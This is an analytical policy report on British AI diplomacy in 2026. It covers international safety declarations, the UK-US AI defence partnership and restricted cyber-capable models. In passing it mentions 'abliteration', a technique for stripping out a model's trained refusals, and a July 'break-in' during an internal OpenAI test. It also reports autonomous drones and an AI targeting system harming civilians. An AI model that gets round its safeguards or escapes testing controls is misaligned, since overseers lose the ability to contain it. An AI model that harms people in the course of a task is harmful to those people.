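| Standards | Governments coordinate common ones | "A single set" for the world | The AI Security Institute to publish proposals |
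| Permanent institution | UN members explore creating one | None proposed | None proposed |

The declaration goes further than the Compact on testing before release. The wording of Burnham's guardrail would allow independent experts to check a model after it was on sale. The declaration also addresses who would look after the standards once Britain's year in the G20 chair ends, though it proposes only exploring an institution, not setting one up.

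The Compact is stronger on incidents because it would require developers to report them to governments. In September the declaration's signatories asked governments to share incident reports, but did not explicitly ask companies to report to governments, which can share only what they know. The Compact also covers intervention and misuse. The declaration leaves both out, even though Stubb had named biological weapons among his worries in an interview that Perspektif cites.

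Both are vague about the same things. Neither defines a serious incident, and the declaration's third request relies on capability thresholds that it doesn't set. At the Seoul summit more than two years earlier, ministers, including Britain's, had promised to work on thresholds for severe risk.

On human control, the principle that the Prime Minister's Office publicised on 30 November came very close to the declaration Burnham had not signed. The declaration's version is also easier for other governments to accept than his September line about elected governments. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, were able to sign it.

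### The pressure to join

Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that calls for Britain to back the declaration had begun before Burnham's speech. Jones argued that the signatories were Britain's natural allies, and that Britain could join them and still act as a broker with Washington.

He was right about the allies. Canada and Australia are fellow members of the Five Eyes, and most of Britain's North Sea neighbours signed. Canada's position also somewhat supports his point about brokering. Its government had backed the idea of an American-led AI coalition at the G7 earlier in the year, and evidently saw no conflict between that and signing the declaration.

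Burnham replied in his speech by talking about bringing initiatives such as Norway's into the G20 plan. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *Burnham*, presents this remark alongside the criticism of him for not signing. The remark is a reasonable account of what Britain might do with the declaration, but it doesn't explain why Britain couldn't also sign it.

The most likely reason Britain did not sign is that it wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration. Trump had attacked global control of AI a few hours earlier, and an institution able to verify what American companies were doing would come close to that. Ministers may also have been wary of endorsing mandatory tests that British law doesn't require. Neither reason is very strong, because the signatories agreed only to explore an institution, and Burnham was about to annoy Trump anyway by calling for global standards.

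He may also have wanted an initiative of his own, since a prime minister gets more credit for leading one than for adding his name to Norway's. At the Labour conference later that month, as Breese reported, he promised a "new global code" for AI through the G20, again presenting the work as a British project.

### Davey's treaty

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, called for a treaty to pause the development of superintelligent AI and for a new international agency to oversee safety, Hits Radio reported. His proposal was much stronger than the declaration, which includes a similar institution in its third request but nothing equivalent to the pause.

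The government had already rejected a related idea at home, a ban on superintelligence. Stan traces the idea to a proposal by Labour MP Alex Sobel.

Narayan, the AI minister, later claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese reports that he gave two reasons: the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is different from a legal ban on the training.

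Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not address Davey's point. A treaty is supposed to stop other countries from building superintelligence, and British copyright law has little influence over what a company trains in California.

Davey's plan would work only if both the United States and China stopped, because a pause would mostly give the lead to whichever kept going. Each would also need a way to check that the other had stopped, probably by inspecting data centres and tracking large training runs. An agency would have to develop those methods before any government could safely rely on the treaty, so anyone who wants Davey's pause has a good reason to support the declaration's more modest request as a first step.

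### What Britain signed in November

On 9 November, seven weeks after the launch, Britain signed a new Paris Declaration that builds on the Norwegian-Finnish one. Norway, Finland, France, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists the Norwegian-Finnish call among the efforts that laid the groundwork. It is separate from the Paris declaration that Britain refused to sign in February 2025.

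The United States did not sign. At the four AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, Britain had signed only what the Americans signed. This was therefore a change, and stronger evidence of British independence than anything in Burnham's speech.

Parts of the Paris text are also more specific than the September declaration:

- Developers commit to having a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.
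- Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, a protection missing from the Compact.
- The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a shared public repository.
- Developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique for stripping out a model's trained refusals, while wanting to keep the benefits of open-weight models.

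OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the declaration. The July break-in happened during an internal OpenAI test, so a shutdown commitment limited to released products would not have covered it.

Other parts of the text are softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so they could refuse in many cases. The parties promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but Britain has no binding safety standards for frontier models. The proposal for an institution has been reduced to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the text, nor did Germany, which had signed the September declaration.

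Three days later Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to look for ways that British and Norwegian initiatives could "reinforce cooperation" in international bodies. They also want the AI Security Institute to share its testing practices with AI Norway. The statement is a first step towards keeping Burnham's promise to include Norway's work in his G20 plan, but it creates no legal obligations.

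Britain has not announced a change of mind about the September declaration, which its sponsors left open for other leaders to endorse. Its refusal to sign is harder to explain after Paris, because Burnham has now accepted outside evaluation, incident reporting and common technical standards alongside Norway and Finland. Signing the declaration would mainly add mandatory tests before release and a possible UN institution.

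### A willing group or a wider forum

The September group's obvious weakness is that it does not include the United States or China. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised doubts about global rules without those two countries. The doubts are fair, because even full agreement among the members would give them no direct power over a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

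Some international agreements have worked well without the great powers. Canada, Norway and others negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines while the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and the treaty's members then destroyed tens of millions of mines. But those governments owned the mines they destroyed. Most of the governments that signed in September have no frontier AI developers to restrain, so they would have to rely on companies wanting to sell in their markets.

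That gives them some influence over the products American companies sell, less over models that companies use only internally, and less still over open-weight models. A forum that includes the United States and China is worth a lot of patience for addressing the dangers of those last two kinds of model.

But Burnham did not have to choose between them in September. The signatories had asked for common standards without saying where governments should negotiate them, and at least six G20 members, including France, had signed within two days. Those governments will attend in Manchester whatever Britain does. Signing would have given Burnham a say in how the group developed its ideas while he was still persuading the others.

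If the group turned its requests into law and began to keep untested models off its markets, Britain would then have to decide whether to adopt the same rule, possibly while chairing talks with an American government that opposed it. Britain would also have testing capacity that the group badly needs, because the AI Security Institute could run some of the tests for members without testers of their own.

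## The AI defence partnership with the United States

In his one sentence on the defence partnership, Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain was developing it with the United States "to protect our critical national infrastructure". The Prime Minister's Office had given slightly more detail that morning in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), which called it an "AI and Autonomy partnership" and named the two bodies that would do the work: the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in Britain's Ministry of Defence and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

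The two bodies are supposed to speed up delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities", meaning systems that both countries' forces can rely on and use together. Downing Street said they would help protect infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space" by detecting threats and deterring adversaries. Navies and air forces patrol these areas, so the partnership looks broader and more military than the speech implied.

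Downing Street announced the partnership alongside a weapons test, but it would be wrong to call it a weapons programme, because neither government has named a weapon that it will develop. The test took place in British waters the week before the announcement, when a 12-metre undersea drone called Excalibur fired a heavyweight torpedo designed to sink ships and submarines. Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. The test was part of AUKUS, the two countries' defence pact with Australia, and Downing Street said the AI partnership would build on AUKUS technology.

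The British taskforce is also new. Starmer announced it in June 2026. GovCon Exec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment* reports that it is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls and that its early priorities include AI-enabled swarms. The government's page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, gives its budget as £100 million and lists four areas of work: intelligence and decision-making, electromagnetic and information advantage, military planning, and autonomous systems. None is specifically about protecting hospitals or the power grid from hackers, though better intelligence analysis could help with that.

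### What the two governments have published

The day after the speech, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the British government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. Neither government appears to have published any of these, or the text of an agreement, by early December.

Burnham had his first meeting with Trump on the day of the speech. The Prime Minister's Office's account, *PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (2026), covers trade, migration, Iran, Ukraine, Diego Garcia and the Falklands, but mentions neither AI nor the partnership. Such accounts leave a lot out, but this one does not support City AM's headline that the two leaders had struck a deal.

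Military secrecy may explain some of the silence, but Britain published the text of its AI partnership with Ukraine, the *Joint Declaration of Intent* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), on the day it was agreed in August. According to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), Britain can train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and Ukraine gets help from British researchers and AI companies in return. Nobody has said what Britain and the United States will each give the other.

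### Software flaws and the first Mythos model

Many people who heard Burnham promise to protect infrastructure probably thought of hackers, with good reason. The software that runs banks and power stations contains undiscovered flaws, known as zero-days because its maintainers have had no time to fix them. Defenders have to find each flaw, write a fix and get every affected organisation to install it, because attackers can still exploit the flaw at any organisation that hasn't. AI can greatly speed up the search for flaws, but it helps less when a hospital can't easily switch off its systems for an update.

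On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and that it would not release the model to the public, as Vickers reported for PoliticsHome. Selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with 12 partners, and 40 organisations in all received access, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Vickers found that most informed observers saw the restricted release as partly marketing and partly responsible behaviour.

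British bodies received offers of access, though most had to wait. The AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview early, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. It found that the model could exploit systems with weak security, and left tests against well-defended networks for later. The findings were a serious warning to badly run organisations, but they didn't show how a well-run power company would fare.

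Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that in April the government was also negotiating supervised access to Claude Mythos for British firms through the institute, an arrangement no other country outside the United States had. Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* then reported that British banks could have the model as early as the following week. By then, Anthropic said it had found flaws in every operating system and web browser, and the American bank JPMorgan Chase was already in the programme.

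By June Anthropic had upgraded selected defenders to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. As Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) explains, Fable 5 passes certain cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards and, according to Kelly, only for approved partners. The British institute had seen the first Mythos model early but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

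A defence partnership could guarantee that the institute and the companies running British infrastructure get such models as soon as their American counterparts do. Neither government has announced this guarantee.

### Cyber defence at home

Britain has published much more about its own work. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. At that pace, the tasks become more than five times as long in a year. He also said that every organisation affected by the summer's AI incidents had met its own country's cybersecurity standards, so complying with today's rules is not enough to keep capable agents out.

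Narayan listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Another £210 million was for the security of public services, and £90 million over three years was for the wider economy. The National Cyber Security Centre was leading work on Cyber Shield, a long-term plan for the government and industry to use AI to defend the whole country.

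On 26 November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution but kept making payments. The services were still down on 1 December. The department said it had no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost.

Burnham became more certain about the role of AI as he answered MPs' questions on 30 November. He began by saying that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, and ended by "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street was more cautious that day. The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, or said whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the attack itself.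 AI involvement is plausible, but speed alone is fairly weak evidence for it, because hackers have used ordinary automated tools for decades.

The Prime Minister's Office set out the government's response the same day.

| Measure | What it is meant to do | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and expert-led review at the department | Find the cause and identify lessons for the rest of government | Burnham has asked for both |
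| Cross-government review | Examine every department's cyber defences | Burnham has asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission it |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Toughen the rules for essential services, cover data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours | Not yet law |
| Budget funding | Pay for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review |
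| National Cyber Action Plan | Protect businesses and the public | Due on 9 December, after repeated delays |

Ministers have yet to decide whether the Bill's rules should apply to government services such as the one that hackers had just disrupted. They plan an amendment that commits them only to reviewing the question. The government can hardly argue that it is secure enough to do without the rules. In January, Martin recalls, it admitted that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed and that it could not meet its 2030 target for securing all its organisations against known vulnerabilities.

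Shortly before this attack, the National Cyber Security Centre stressed that AI-assisted attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Ordinary precautions such as installing updates would therefore stop many of them, and for now they probably do more to protect British infrastructure than the partnership does.

### Earlier agreements with Washington

Britain and the United States had worked together on military AI for years before Burnham's announcement. ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech* describes a four-year agreement focused on command and control. Its first project was a shared platform for exchanging data and algorithms, then choosing, testing and deploying AI tools quickly.

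In March 2026 the two defence ministries also signed a declaration on common data standards for systems that detect and stop drones, as Scher (2026) reported for the US Army in *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*. Equipment from different manufacturers often can't exchange information, and a common data format is meant to fix that.

On the civilian side, the two countries' AI institutes signed a cooperation memorandum in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2026, however, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them.

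The most ambitious agreement was the technology deal of September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* includes plans to promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", export chips, data centres and models, and explore working together on secure AI infrastructure. Much of the deal then stalled in the dispute over tax and online safety rules.

The narrower agreements seem to have held up better, perhaps because specialists could keep working while politicians argued about tax. Burnham's partnership is also between specialist teams, which is a good sign, but a trade dispute could still disrupt it. British officials know how sensitive Washington is about American technology companies. Days before Burnham became prime minister, diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target them, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech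 Policy Before Burnham* (2026).

### Trust and dependence

The partnership could help Burnham achieve global standards. Two armed forces that want to use the same autonomous systems have to agree on data formats, tests and the point at which a person can step in. The Manchester Compact's control guardrail lacks this kind of detail. If the British and American teams worked out how to test whether an operator can halt a swarm of drones, civilian regulators could adapt the method for a swarm of software agents. But the teams would have to publish the method first, and armed forces are usually reluctant to reveal how their weapons can be stopped.

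China is likely to see the partnership differently. *英美拟构建AI防务伙伴关系* (观山海, 2026), an article in the military newspaper China Defence News, described AI as a new pillar of the British-American alliance, after nuclear deterrence and intelligence sharing. It suggested that cooperation might move from joint research to rapid military deployment, and listed the AI Security Institute's ability to test frontier models among the things Britain could offer the Americans.

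That reading has some basis. The British taskforce's page lists the institute as a related organisation, without explaining what they do together. It would be good if the institute were checking military AI for dangerous behaviour. But Burnham has also asked it to draft standards for the G20, and Chinese officials who doubt that Britain is neutral will notice its links to a military project with Washington.

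The partnership also makes it harder to explain what Burnham means by human control. He wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", while his defence ministry works on autonomous systems with the Americans. People can keep control of an autonomous system if they set its limits and can intervene, but intervention is hard to guarantee when a drone loses contact with its operator. Cole and Wilkinson cite a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July, reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in Ukraine. They also describe an American strike on a school in Iran, in which an AI system reportedly chose the target using outdated data and the people overseeing it missed the mistake.

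On 20 October the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran told a Conservative MP that Britain was working on military AI through the UN, NATO and a series of international meetings on its responsible use. Her answer, in Anderson and Kumaran (2026), *Armed Conflict*, mentions neither the G20 nor the partnership. Keeping weapons out of the Compact would probably make it easier to agree, but would also create a very large exception to "always".

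Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to go on relying on American military technology, and report worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable or withdraw systems British forces need. The fear is plausible, since the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable earlier this year. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Britain's military dependence on American AI will also make it harder for a prime minister to press the White House for standards it doesn't want.

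The government is trying to build alternatives. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a £500 million unit to back British AI companies and a March 2026 directive for departments to favour British suppliers. On 2 December ministers named the first two winners of another scheme for British AI firms, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). These efforts may eventually reduce the dependence, but are unlikely to reduce it much before the Manchester summit.

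So far, the evidence for the dependence is stronger than the evidence for the trust. Britain regained access to American models in October by negotiating, and no minister appears to have credited the defence partnership. Burnham could make the partnership more useful by asking for the final text to include the Compact's terms: a tested way to halt autonomous systems, prompt reports when they fail, and checks by people outside the two military offices. If the United States refused those terms to a close ally in private, he would at least know what to expect when he asked for them at the G20.
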